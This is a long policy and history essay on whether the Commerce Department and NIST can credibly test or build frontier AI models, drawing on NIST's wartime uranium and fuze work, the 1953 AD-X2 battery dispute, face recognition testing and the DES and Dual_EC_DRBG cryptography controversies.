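# The Commerce Department and NIST as the Civilian Home for US Frontier AI Oversight

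## What the Commerce Department and NIST do, and what AI oversight would ask of them

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce, does the US government's civilian testing of frontier models. These are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, built by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A small center at NIST examines some of them before their public release, with the companies' consent, a practice called pre-deployment evaluation. NIST cannot order a company to hand over a model, hold back a release or pay a fine. The Commerce Department also licenses exports of AI chips and promotes the American AI industry.

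This arrangement raises the questions of whether an agency of this kind can test frontier models in a way that outsiders should believe, and whether it could go further and run a frontier program that builds such models for the government.

### Who reports to whom

The Commerce Department has existed since 1903 to help American business. Its organization order describes its historic mission as "to foster, promote, and develop the foreign and domestic commerce" of the country (Department of Commerce, 2012). Four of its agencies matter for AI. NIST works on measurement and standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of sensitive technology, including advanced chips. The International Trade Administration helps American firms sell abroad. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on telecommunications policy.

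In the Department of Commerce's organization chart, as described in *Accessible Text Description of Exhibit 1 to DOO 1-1* (2012), under secretaries head NIST, BIS and the trade administration, and an assistant secretary heads NTIA. The head of NIST, which measures AI, therefore has the same rank as the heads of BIS, which controls AI exports, and the trade administration, which promotes AI sales.

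All of them work for the Secretary of Commerce. The law gives nearly all of the department's functions to the Secretary personally, who then delegates them. Unless an order provides otherwise, the Secretary keeps equal authority over whatever he has delegated. Under the Department of Commerce's order *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2016), the president appoints NIST's director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to the Secretary and exercises NIST's powers subject to the Secretary's policies and directives. Both orders still appear in the Department of Commerce's index, *Department Organizational Orders*.

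### What the statute allows

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. When it renamed the agency in 1988, it also wrote a commercial purpose into the law. Under the U.S. Code, the aim is to strengthen the agency's ability "to enhance the competitiveness of American industry" while it continues to provide the measurements that commerce, technical progress and public safety depend on.

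*Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, sets out NIST's powers. NIST may assist industry, keep the national standards of measurement, develop methods for testing materials, equipment and systems, advise government and companies on technical problems, and work with others to write standards. The section also lists 32 activities, which include selling reference materials and studying computer systems. The last is a catch-all for anything similar that the director thinks appropriate. These powers are broad for a laboratory, but they do not include licensing an AI product, forbidding its sale or punishing its maker.

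In January 2021, Congress added a section on AI to the U.S. Code. It directs NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It also allows NIST's director to support work on benchmarks, auditing and robustness. In 2022 Congress added testbeds, including ones that examine how AI systems fail or are compromised by attacks. The framework may not require anyone to use particular technology products or services. As of August 2025, the section did not create a center for testing frontier models or require developers to submit them. The existing center operates under NIST's general powers and a designation by the Secretary of Commerce.

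NIST calls itself a "non-regulatory agency", but Congress has given it the power to compel evidence in some investigations. After a deadly building failure, NIST investigators can enter the site and subpoena evidence, as the agency explains in *What is the National Construction Safety Team (NCST) Act?*. They investigated the World Trade Center collapses and the 2003 Station nightclub fire. They cannot find anyone at fault or require a city to adopt the building code they recommend. Congress has not given NIST a similar subpoena power for AI models.

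A reasonable argument for keeping a measurement agency weak in this way is that companies will be franker with engineers who cannot punish them. Congress followed that logic in cybersecurity. When a firm gives NIST information for its voluntary standards on protecting critical infrastructure, no federal, state or local agency may use that information to regulate anyone, though existing reporting duties remain in force. The AI section has no equivalent provision, so an AI developer has less statutory protection than a power company. The argument against keeping NIST weak is that if it finds a dangerous capability and the developer ignores the finding, NIST can take no further action on its own.

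### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Much of NIST's influence comes through voluntary consensus standards, which are technical standards that industry, government and other parties agree on. Nobody has to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. "Consensus" refers to the process of writing them. Under federal guidance, as summarized by ASTM, a private standards organization, that process should be open and balanced and provide due process.

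Toy safety shows how a voluntary standard can become binding. ASTM, a private standards body, had published a voluntary safety specification for toys called F963. In 2008 Congress passed a consumer safety law that made it mandatory, and from then on, as ASTM announced in *Safer Children's Toys*, every toy sold in the United States had to meet it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a regulator, enforces the standard and identifies in its rules which edition is binding. The 2008 law also set a procedure for revisions, which the commission followed when it issued its *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024).

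A buyer can also make a standard binding, on a smaller scale, by writing it into a contract that the seller must meet or lose the sale. Federal agencies have reason to do this because a 1995 law directs them to adopt voluntary consensus standards wherever possible, according to NIST's *Documentary Standards*. Some of NIST's own publications also bind federal agencies under particular statutes, while states and companies mostly adopt them by choice, according to IEEE's *Nist Standards*. An AI testing standard could become binding by any of these routes without NIST becoming a regulator, but someone other than NIST would have to require it.

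### One center, three names

The testing center opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Department of Commerce said it would stay within NIST and coordinate with other bureaus, including BIS. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, as Open Magazine reported in *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

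The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. On its NIST page, it commits to signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also publishes voluntary guidance, including a draft on how to measure "uplift", roughly the difference a model makes to what a person can accomplish. According to NIST, the draft is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

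### Testing, regulating and building

"Oversight" is a loose word, and people use it of Commerce when they mean quite different jobs.

Testing a model means finding out what it can do. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the center's recruiting page from December 2025, outlines the work. In cybersecurity, evaluators examine whether a model can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and automate the steps in between. In biology, they examine whether it can predict and design molecules. They also have to check whether a benchmark is statistically valid, whether a second AI model used to grade the answers grades them correctly, and how much uncertainty surrounds the score. The tester's job is done once there is a finding, even if it is alarming and no one acts on it.

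The most demanding way to regulate AI developers is approval regulation, in which a company must demonstrate safety before the government gives permission. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider applying it at three points: training a model, publishing its weights (the numbers that training produces, which others can use to run the model) and selling access to it online. They draw on existing regulatory regimes. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory studies through clinical trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues construction permits and operating licenses, and requires reactors to have accident-prevention features.

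Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before any US agency could set up such a regime for AI. Their main reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic and political weight. They also worry that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, which a statute alone would not fix. The same agency can both test and regulate. The European Union's AI Office, for example, can demand documents from providers, evaluate their models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. EU legislators chose to combine these roles, and an agency's skill at testing does not by itself give it the power to regulate.

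Running a frontier program would make the government an operator rather than an overseer. It would have to hire researchers, obtain chips and electricity, train models, guard them against theft and decide who may use them. Some proposals would enlarge Commerce's technical role. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists argues for a laboratory at the department alongside a stronger testing center, and presents the laboratory partly as a way to advance exports. But a national laboratory need not train frontier models, so supporting one does not necessarily mean supporting a frontier program.

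### Five conditions

In any of these jobs, an agency's credibility depends on its access to models, technical competence, independence, legal authority and resources. The specific requirements differ for a tester and an operator, and an agency can meet one of these conditions but not another.

A tester needs access to the model before anything else. A login to the finished product is a poor substitute for fuller access, since safeguards can hide an ability that a determined user, or a thief who stole the weights, might recover. The tester needs the model before release, preferably also in a version with the safeguards removed, and enough time for the results to change plans. The center gets these things only to the extent that companies agree to provide them. An operator already has its own models but lacks the training methods, data and engineering techniques that companies treat as trade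 secrets. It must buy them, hire people who know them or rediscover them.

Testers need to be competent mainly because low scores are ambiguous. A model may fail a hacking exercise because it cannot hack, or because the evaluators gave it bad tools and instructions. An inexperienced team will mistake its own errors for evidence that the model is safe. The center therefore recruits AI engineers, cyber specialists, structural biologists and people who know how to validate a measurement. An operator needs most of these people too, but it also needs staff who can complete a very large training run and keep the resulting model secure, so skill at testing models does not prove that a team can build one.

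A testing office whose head answers to a cabinet secretary needs at least enough independence to choose its tests, report unwelcome results and publish what security allows, without a company or political superior softening the text. The two department orders do not shield test results from the Secretary. The center must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes it a promoter as well as an examiner. A tester that depends on companies' goodwill for access also has a reason not to annoy them. An agency that builds models for a public program, by contrast, should take direction from elected officials, but it needs an outside examiner so that it does not judge its own work.

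A tester needs little legal authority as long as developers cooperate. NIST can already develop test methods, sign research agreements and give advice. If a developer refuses, NIST would need something like the building investigators' subpoena power, or a law making testing a condition of release. A regulator needs that law from the outset. An operator can do without power over private developers, but it needs a legal basis for building the models, acquiring what goes into them and settling who owns and may use them. NIST's catch-all clause covers activities "similar to those specified", which would include a frontier training program only on a broad reading.

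Finally, oversight needs sustained funding that matches the job. A tester pays for specialists, secure premises and enough computing power to run other people's models many times. An operator must also pay for training, including the chips, buildings and power supply, and must pay again for each new model because frontier models are soon surpassed. For all of NIST's work under the AI section, Congress authorized $64 million in fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, the last year in the schedule. An authorization only permits funding, and appropriators may provide less.

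## The standards bureau in uranium and weapons research, 1939 to 1953

NIST has run programs before. Under its old name, the National Bureau of Standards, it was in charge of the government's first uranium research in 1939, and it designed fuzes and guided bombs during the Second World War. In 1953 a Secretary of Commerce tried to remove its director in a dispute over a powder for car batteries. The uranium work could support doubts that a measurement agency can run an urgent program, and the fuze work could support the opposite view, but both arguments would be incomplete.

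### Briggs and the uranium committee

In the fall of 1939 Alexander Sachs brought President Roosevelt a letter from Albert Einstein and urged him to support research on uranium. Physicists had recently found that uranium atoms could split and release energy, and a bomb might be possible if each splitting atom could set off others in a chain reaction. Roosevelt gave the question to Lyman Briggs, the bureau's director, and appointed an Army and a Navy ordnance officer to serve with him on an Advisory Committee on Uranium. The committee first met on October 21, 1939. It was the only uranium committee with official status until the summer of 1940, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Early in 1940 it recommended limited federal funding for separating uranium's isotopes and for Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard's chain reaction work at Columbia University, according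 to *The Manhattan Project*.

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium 238. In March 1940 John Dunning at Columbia showed that the rare isotope, uranium 235, was the one that split when slow neutrons hit it. Researchers could try to separate the two isotopes, or they could stack natural uranium in a "pile" with graphite or heavy water, which slow neutrons. A working pile would also turn some uranium 238 into plutonium, a new element that looked just as promising for a bomb. NIST's *World War II Research (1941-45)*, a chapter of its official history, lists what Briggs's committee still did not know that summer: whether a chain reaction was possible, whether anyone could separate the isotopes on a large scale, and whether there would be enough sufficiently pure graphite or heavy water.

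A year later, in July 1941, the committee was still proposing only $335,000 in grants for an effort that eventually cost more than $2 billion. Half of the money was for a pilot plant to make heavy water, which played little part in the wartime project. Centrifuge work would get $95,000, uranium chemistry $30,000, gaseous diffusion $25,000, other separation methods $10,000 and plutonium $8,000. Gaseous diffusion and plutonium, which together accounted for a tenth of the proposed money, both became routes to a bomb.

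By then other people were losing patience. British reports in the spring of 1941 that Germany was making heavy water in quantity in Norway had brought demands for greater effort and more results. The work left Briggs's hands in stages:

- In June 1940 the government set up the National Defense Research Committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush to develop new weapons, and the uranium committee came under it.
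- In June 1941 Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, also under Bush and with direct access to the president, partly to speed up the uranium work. Briggs's committee became its S-1 Section. The new office gave isotope separation to groups under Ernest Lawrence and Harold Urey, and plutonium to Arthur Compton's group in Chicago.
- A week before Pearl Harbor the S-1 Section recommended an all-out effort to build a bomb.
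- In June 1942 James Conant took over a smaller S-1 executive committee, with Briggs as an ordinary member, and the Army Corps of Engineers took on construction of the plants.
- In August 1942 the Army's part became the Manhattan District, which Brigadier General Leslie Groves directed. In May 1943 the Army took over the research contracts as well.

### Why the committee was slow

Some evidence supports blaming a standards laboratory's habits. Briggs believed that a bomb of usable size would probably need separated isotopes, but that nobody should build a pilot plant until further study had shown which separation method was best. A standards laboratory ought to compare methods carefully before committing to one. The wartime project later put time ahead of money and built several kinds of plant at once, without waiting to learn which method was best.

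Some of the caution was more personal than institutional. Briggs was more interested in uranium as a source of power than as a weapon. In June 1941, when a New Hampshire man wrote to the White House worried about atomic energy, Briggs replied that there was no need "to feel unduly alarmed about smashing atoms", since the process had so far taken far more energy than it gave back.

But the scientific doubt was real, and people well outside the bureau shared it. Edwin McMillan, who had helped discover elements beyond uranium in 1940, put off further work on plutonium to develop radar, which seemed more urgent. As late as November 1941, estimates of the uranium 235 needed for a bomb ranged from 2 to 100 kilograms. Fermi had built an experimental pile by the end of that year, but it failed to sustain a reaction, mainly because traces of boron in the uranium absorbed the neutrons. Money for giant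 plants would not have solved that problem, though more money for chemistry might have solved it sooner.

The bureau's standards culture was an asset in tackling the impurities that were holding up the physics, and its own chemists did much to solve the problem. Clement Rodden's group devised a reliable way to measure boron in graphite, which let manufacturers make a much purer product. In the summer of 1941, James Hoffman's group found that ether would extract uranium oxide almost free of impurities.

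Small budgets explain less of the delay than they seem to, because the committee itself proposed them, mostly out of doubt. Secrecy explains even less. It kept people ignorant (one bureau scientist studying uranium's energy states thought the metal was for a small power plant in aircraft or submarines), but there is little sign that it delayed the main decisions before 1942. The most likely explanation is that the advisory committee faced a question nobody could yet answer, and its chairman, a cautious man who also had a laboratory of a thousand people to run, kept asking for studies somewhat after he should have taken a risk.

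After the Army took over, the bureau went back to measuring. It could not have run the crash program to build the bomb, but its measurements were indispensable to that program. Little more than 60 of its staff worked on the bomb full time. They served as the project's central laboratory for checking the purity of uranium and other materials, and by the end of 1945 they had received nearly 9,000 samples and completed almost 30,000 analyses.

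That warning applies only in part to a frontier AI program at NIST. In 1939 no company had achieved a chain reaction, and the government could bring the whole field together by giving contracts to a few universities. A federal AI program would start behind private firms that already have working models, trained staff and customers. The wartime scientists also had a fixed goal, and their main question was settled once a bomb had exploded, whereas a frontier model stays at the frontier only for months.

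### Fuzes and the Bat

The bureau's fuze project began under the same director while the uranium committee was still hesitating, so it is hard to blame the uranium delay on the institution. A proximity fuze sets off a bomb or shell when it comes near the target instead of when it hits. The radio version is a transmitter and receiver about the size of a light bulb that fires when the echo of its own waves from a plane or the ground is strong enough. Rounds with proximity fuzes were 5 to 20 times as effective as rounds with ordinary ones.

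Bush's committee split the work in November 1940. A group at the Carnegie Institution of Washington, and later at Johns Hopkins University, developed the fuze for spinning artillery shells. The bureau developed fuzes for bombs and rockets, and later for mortar rounds. Eight people started on December 28, 1940, and by April they had tested crude models, only a third of which worked. When they dropped the models from 10,000 feet or more, vibration overwhelmed the radio tubes. The engineers then mounted every part rigidly, sealed the circuits in wax and switched to small hearing-aid tubes, which manufacturers later toughened.

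In May 1942 the Army asked for a fuze for a new 4.5-inch rocket. Once the parties had agreed on its dimensions, the team finished the design in two days, and a month after the request it was running tests off the North Carolina coast. The bureau's shops made more than a thousand radio and light-sensitive fuzes to work out the faults. Industry then made almost 400,000 of each type in 1943. The light-sensitive fuze was useless at night, and work on it ended that October because the radio fuze had succeeded. For bombs, the engineers replaced batteries, which failed in the cold at high altitude, with a small generator powered by a vane that turned as the bomb fell. Manufacturers made about a million of these bomb fuzes.

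The fuze work was a clear engineering success, but it is harder to argue that it had much effect on the war. Industry produced nearly 2 million fuzes to the bureau's designs, but NIST cites an estimate that probably no more than 20,000 were used in Europe and the Pacific. The bureau had delivered on time, but it did not decide whether the fuzes would be used. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Air Force decided against using them at all, for fear that the Germans would recover one and copy it. They were not generally released until December 1944, and the bomb fuze had its first major combat use in February 1945, in the bombardment before the Iwo Jima landing.

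The Bat began in early 1942, when the National Defense Research Committee asked the bureau to take over the aerodynamics and controls of a winged bomb that was giving its designers trouble. An operator on the ground was supposed to steer the first version by watching a television picture from its nose, but interference, noise and vibration ruined the picture and the controls kept failing. The group then built a radar version, the Pelican, which followed the echoes of a radar beam from the plane that had dropped it. In the rush toward production the team let small instrument faults through, and these spoiled the production tests. The Pelican never went overseas, although it had a longer range than the Bat. The Bat carried its own transmitter, so it needed no help after release. Scientists at Bell Telephone Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the radar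 pilot, while the bureau's staff worked out how to make the bomb fly straight. Navy patrol squadrons used the Bat effectively against Japanese shipping in the last months of the war, and NIST describes it as the first fully automatic guided missile to succeed in combat.

This work more than doubled the bureau's staff, from 950 in 1939 to 2,263 in 1943. More than 400 people, including Army and Navy groups, worked on fuzes in the last two years of the war, and more than 100 on guided missiles. Total funds rose from a little over $3 million in fiscal 1941 to $13.5 million in 1944, when other agencies were supplying almost twice as much as Congress appropriated directly. Pay was a problem even then. The bureau hired boys too young for the armed forces as shop assistants, and nearly all of them left for the defense industries within a year or two.

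So a standards agency can run an urgent development program, given the right kind of job. The fuze team had a customer who wanted a specific device, money from outside the bureau's own budget, and a proving ground where it could see whether a fuze went off at the right height. Firms such as Zenith and Philco did the manufacturing. Building one fuze cost little compared with producing a million, so the bureau could develop the device in its own shops and leave most of the spending to industry. A frontier model is different because nearly all the expense comes before the first copy is finished, and extra copies cost almost nothing.

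### The battery additive

The AD-X2 affair concerned testing, which NIST does for AI today. AD-X2 was a powder that Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer in Oakland, California, sold as a treatment for worn-out lead-acid batteries. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, NIST's official account, the bureau's chemists found that the powder contained sodium sulfate (Glauber's salt) and magnesium sulfate (Epsom salt), with much of the water driven off. The bureau had been testing battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped.

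Ritchie had many satisfied customers, some of them experienced battery men, but they may have been satisfied even if the powder did nothing. A neglected battery will often recover if charged slowly over several cycles, and Ritchie told customers in his instructions to charge it that way. Without an untreated battery charged the same way for comparison, nobody could tell whether the powder had helped.

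The bureau did not handle the early stages well. Its policy was never to endorse or condemn a brand by name. It tested AD-X2 in January 1949 and did not disclose the test, but in 1950 it let the National Better Business Bureau, a private body, publish the finding and name the product. Ritchie's distributors began writing to Congress. By early 1952, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024), 29 members of Congress had contacted the bureau about the additive. The Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office, which police false advertising and mail fraud, wanted their own tests.

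Allen Astin, a veteran of the fuze project who had become acting director in 1951, tried to end the argument with a test that Ritchie would have to accept. He started with Ritchie's own procedure and negotiated changes to it. The staff put AD-X2 in half the batteries, chosen at random. Only Astin had the key, so the scientists taking the measurements did not know which batteries had been treated. Afterward, a panel that included Ritchie's people examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart.

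The agreement broke down over when to dilute the acid. Ritchie wanted the testers to replace some acid with water whenever the acid in a cell exceeded a set density. The powder makes the acid slightly denser, so treated cells would have reached the limit sooner and received water that untreated cells did not. The bureau proposed a higher limit and the same dilution for every cell in a charging line. Astin thought Ritchie had agreed, but nobody wrote it down. When the bureau reported in July 1952 that the additive had no beneficial effect, Ritchie called the change "a ruinous deviation" and rejected the result.

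That December the staff of the Senate's small business committee wrongly announced that tests at MIT had vindicated AD-X2. The MIT group had found some effects in very dilute acid but drew no conclusion about the product's commercial value. The bureau repeated the work and could confirm only one of eight findings, a difference in bubble size during charging, which did not matter in ordinary use. Between March 1952 and May 1953 its staff tested the powder on 126 batteries.

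The Eisenhower administration took office in January 1953. Its Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, a businessman, had promised a better climate for business. He assigned Assistant Secretary Craig Sheaffer, the former head of a pen company, to look into the matter. In late February the Post Office issued a fraud order that stopped Ritchie's mail, then suspended the order three days later after Weeks intervened. On March 4 Sheaffer stopped the bureau from giving out information on battery additives. On March 24 he told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. The cover of the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated April 16, carries a notice that only the Department of Commerce could release it to the public.

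Weeks told the Senate committee that the bureau's staff were not objective enough "because they discount entirely the play of the market place". This was a hopeless view of evidence, and the newspapers seized on it. His argument about the bureau's power was stronger. He observed that the bureau could not regulate anyone, but its findings could lead the Federal Trade Commission to stop a product's advertising and the Post Office to stop its mail, and a small firm had little defense against that. Senator Homer Ferguson pressed Astin on the same point, and Astin replied that other agencies did the regulating. But a test result from an agency with no powers can still ruin a business once agencies with powers rely on it, which is why businesses put pressure on the tester.

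It is less certain that Astin lost his job over the test results alone. Physics Today noted in May 1953 that Weeks and his associates had reportedly told journalists they would have asked for Astin's resignation anyway. But Weeks's public statement was almost entirely about AD-X2, and no previous director had been asked to resign when administrations changed.

### How Astin kept his job

The law did not protect Astin, because he served at the president's pleasure and a 1950 act had vested the bureau's functions in the Secretary. But as many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave. Wilbur Hinman, who headed its weapons work, warned in a memorandum that without a fair and open settlement his divisions would be "completely impotent in less than a year", with serious damage to the guided missile program. Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific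 society, to review the battery tests, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed at least temporarily. On April 17, the day before the resignation was to take effect, Weeks agreed to let Astin stay, while insisting that the arrangement was not permanent.

He later gave up that position too and, as Time reported, called Astin "a member of my team". *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (Physics Today, 1953) reported that the Academy's committee of eleven scientists judged the bureau's tests "excellent" and agreed that the material was "without merit". The historian Joseph Martin (2025), who describes the affair as a political battle over science, credits censures from dozens of scientific organizations for Weeks's retreat. The official history gives more weight to Bronk's bargaining. The two explanations are compatible, since Bronk's refusal would have carried less force if scientists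 had not already been in revolt. Astin remained director until 1969.

The settlement was only a partial victory for the bureau. Weeks had also set up a committee under Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to examine the bureau as a whole. One of the committee's recommendations was that the Secretary decide policy on tests of commercial products and the director answer for the technical work. This division protects findings from political editing, but it lets a politician decide whether the bureau runs such tests at all.

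An AI tester at Commerce would be in a weaker position than Astin. The bureau did not need Ritchie's consent, since other agencies could send it samples of AD-X2, and MIT could run its own experiments. Few outsiders can repeat a test on an unreleased model, and they cannot read the results if those are classified, so a modern equivalent of the Academy committee would depend on the government and the developer for its evidence. Both testers have to prove a negative, which no finite set of tests quite does, but the consequences of a mistake differ. Had the bureau been wrong to find no effect in AD-X2, Ritchie would have lost sales on a harmless product. If a tester wrongly finds no dangerous ability in a model, the harm falls on the public, and the company whose goodwill the tester needs has no reason to complain.

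### The weapons laboratories leave

The Kelly Committee also brought an end to the bureau's weapons work, which the Korean War had made larger than it was in the Second World War. In fiscal 1953, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*, the bureau had $7.4 million directly from Congress and $40.1 million from other agencies, nearly all of it from the military and the Atomic Energy Commission. Proximity fuzes and guided missiles accounted for $20 million. The bureau's authorized staff was 4,781, the most in its history.

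Meanwhile the work that only the bureau could do was shrinking. Its direct appropriation had fallen from $8.7 million in 1950, and the committee called the effect on the basic programs "tragic". The weapons divisions crowded the buildings, brought in security rules that suited nobody else, and drew staff away from measurement. They probably also made it harder to get money from Congress. Representative Prince Preston told Astin that if his budget were cut, nothing would stop the bureau from going to the Navy for a project to make up the difference.

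The committee concluded that weapons development did not belong at the bureau except in wartime. In September 1953, three ordnance divisions and the missile division, about 2,000 people, moved to the military. The bureau was slow to benefit. Its direct appropriation for fiscal 1954 was only $5.7 million, and other agencies still paid for more than three quarters of its work that year. Their share did not fall below half until fiscal 1959.

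Hosting a large program for someone else had left the bureau with plenty of money but too little for its main job, and a frontier AI program at NIST could do the same to the testing center. The parallel is imperfect, because fuzes had little to do with the standard volt, whereas people who can train a large model are often the people best able to test one. Training and testing might therefore help each other, or the competition for staff might get worse. The Kelly Committee had seen both effects at the bureau. It wanted to keep the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratory work, which often added to the bureau's abilities, and to move the weapons divisions out.

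## Measuring cryptography, software and AI, 1973 to 2023

After its weapons divisions left, the bureau returned to measurement, and from the 1970s it increasingly measured software. Laboratories measure voltage using an agreed definition of the volt, but there is no such definition for the security of a cipher or the accuracy of a face recognition program, so someone has to choose a metric before anyone can measure them.

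NIST usually defines the quantity to be measured, builds a test that everyone takes on the same terms, states the result's uncertainty, invites comment and publishes. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, by the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey (2015), describes how NIST routinely develops computer security standards by publishing a draft, taking public comments for 30 to 90 days and then revising the text. This practice has worked well in face recognition testing. In cryptography, NIST once went ahead despite hearing valid objections, which damaged its reputation.

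### How the face recognition test works

NIST runs a recurring test of face recognition software, formerly called the Face Recognition Vendor Test and now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. In one-to-one matching, the software compares two photos, such as a photo of a traveler and a passport picture, and decides whether they show the same person. In one-to-many matching, it searches a gallery of photos for a face, as police do with mugshots.

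NIST tests face recognition algorithms on photos it keeps private, so that developers cannot tune their software to them. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people to test one-to-many matching. Developers submit the algorithms, which are mostly prototypes from commercial laboratories. Each is a compiled library, which NIST can run but not read, and must fit an interface that NIST specifies (NIST, 2020). NIST can therefore measure an algorithm's accuracy without learning how it works, which makes it easier for companies to take part.

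The algorithm gives each pair of photos a similarity score and counts any score above a chosen threshold as a match. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. Neither rate means much alone, because software that rejected every pair would have a false match rate of zero. To compare algorithms fairly, NIST holds the false match rate fixed and ranks them by their false non-match rates.

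In a result from early 2026, for example, the company Iris ID's algorithm missed about 1 genuine pair in 93 (a false non-match rate of 0.0108) when set to accept one false pair in a million (a false match rate of 0.000001), Biometric Update reported. It ranked 112th in that category, in a field of more than 350 algorithms.

Whether a false match rate of one in a million is safe depends on the use. A search of 12 million mugshots at that rate would return about 12 wrong people on average, so one-to-many systems need a much stricter threshold than passport gates do.

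Measuring rare errors also takes a lot of data. If a test finds no errors in n independent trials, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that false matches are rarer than one in a million would take about three million comparisons without an error, and more if the same faces appear in more than one pair.

NIST then publishes the accuracy figures next to the developers' names. In 2020 it was updating the one-to-many report roughly every month. The bureau avoided naming brands in the AD-X2 years, but face recognition companies enter by choice, and a high ranking helps them sell. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced its results in a press release. The company reported first place in every mugshot scenario, including a search of 12 million identities, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest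 NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

### The 2019 findings on race, age and sex

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. In December 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka examined those differences in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. According to NIST's announcement, relayed in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019), most of the algorithms had such differences, though their size depended on the algorithm, the task and the photos. A false match can let a stranger through a gate or, in a police search, put an innocent person on a list of suspects, while a false non-match may only delay a traveler, who can try again or show a document.

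The Security Industry Association (2020) drew a more favorable conclusion from the same report, arguing that it confirmed the technology worked far better across racial groups than the press had suggested. The two readings are compatible, since most algorithms can have a problem that the best ones largely avoid. For an agency buying one product, that product's figures matter far more than the average. The agency can look them up because NIST names developers, but NIST could not make any agency do so, and it did not say what difference between groups would be too large.

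Developers have since replaced the software tested in 2019 many times. The program continues. NIST has had to pause its face and iris tests for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)*, but companies were still announcing new results in August 2026.

### The Data Encryption Standard

Cryptography is harder to test because nobody can collect a sample of future attacks. People trust a cipher when many capable attackers have tried to break it and failed. In the 1970s most of the capable attackers in the United States worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's communications and intercepts those of other countries.

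In 1973 the bureau asked for proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified federal data. IBM supplied a design, and in 1977 the bureau issued it as the Data Encryption Standard. The NSA had advised on the design, including changes to its "S-boxes", the lookup tables that scramble the data. For years the public got no explanation of the changes, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 academic cryptographers published a powerful new attack called differential cryptanalysis, which the tables resisted well.

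The critics' other complaint, that the key was too short, was correct. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in less than three days by trying them in turn. Outsiders could have calculated this weakness in 1977, but they had to take the tables on trust for more than a decade.

NIST chose the successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, through an open international competition. Entrants published their designs and tried to break each other's, and a Belgian design won in 2000. This was a much better way to earn confidence, but NIST did not use it for every standard.

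### A random number generator with a possible back door

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable. A deterministic random bit generator stretches a short random seed into a long stream of bits that software uses to make keys. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys and read the messages.

The NSA designed one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, around elliptic curves, whose points can be combined by a kind of addition and so multiplied by whole numbers. The multiplication is easy, but the designers assumed that nobody could work backward from the result to the number. The generator uses two public points, P and Q, and a secret number s. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the resulting point's horizontal coordinate. It also multiplies P by s and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

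Suppose whoever chose the two points knows a number e for which P = eQ. After seeing an output, that person can try all 65,536 possible values of the 16 bits that the generator left off, one of which gives the point sQ. Multiplying that point by e gives e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, which contains the generator's next secret number. That person can then predict all later output. To everyone else the output still looks random, and they cannot tell whether anybody knows e.

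NIST and the NSA worked on the generator in two overlapping projects, an industry standard begun in 1998 and NIST's own publication, SP 800-90. Cryptographers pointed out the possible back door during the drafting, and also found a slight statistical bias in the output. The bias was a separate fault, but fixing it would have made the back door impractical to use.

NIST left the bias in. It responded to the back door by adding a procedure for generating new points that nobody could have rigged, but it still recommended the original points, and products submitted for NIST validation had to include them. As far as Kelsey could tell, nobody ever used the safer procedure.

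*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, records the reasons NIST later gave outside reviewers. The Defense Department was already using the generator as written, and NIST thought a back door unlikely. NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they believed there was a trapdoor, when the right question was "Should we include an algorithm in our standards that could have a trapdoor?" They were right, because anyone could answer that question without knowing whether a trapdoor existed, which nobody outside the NSA could know.

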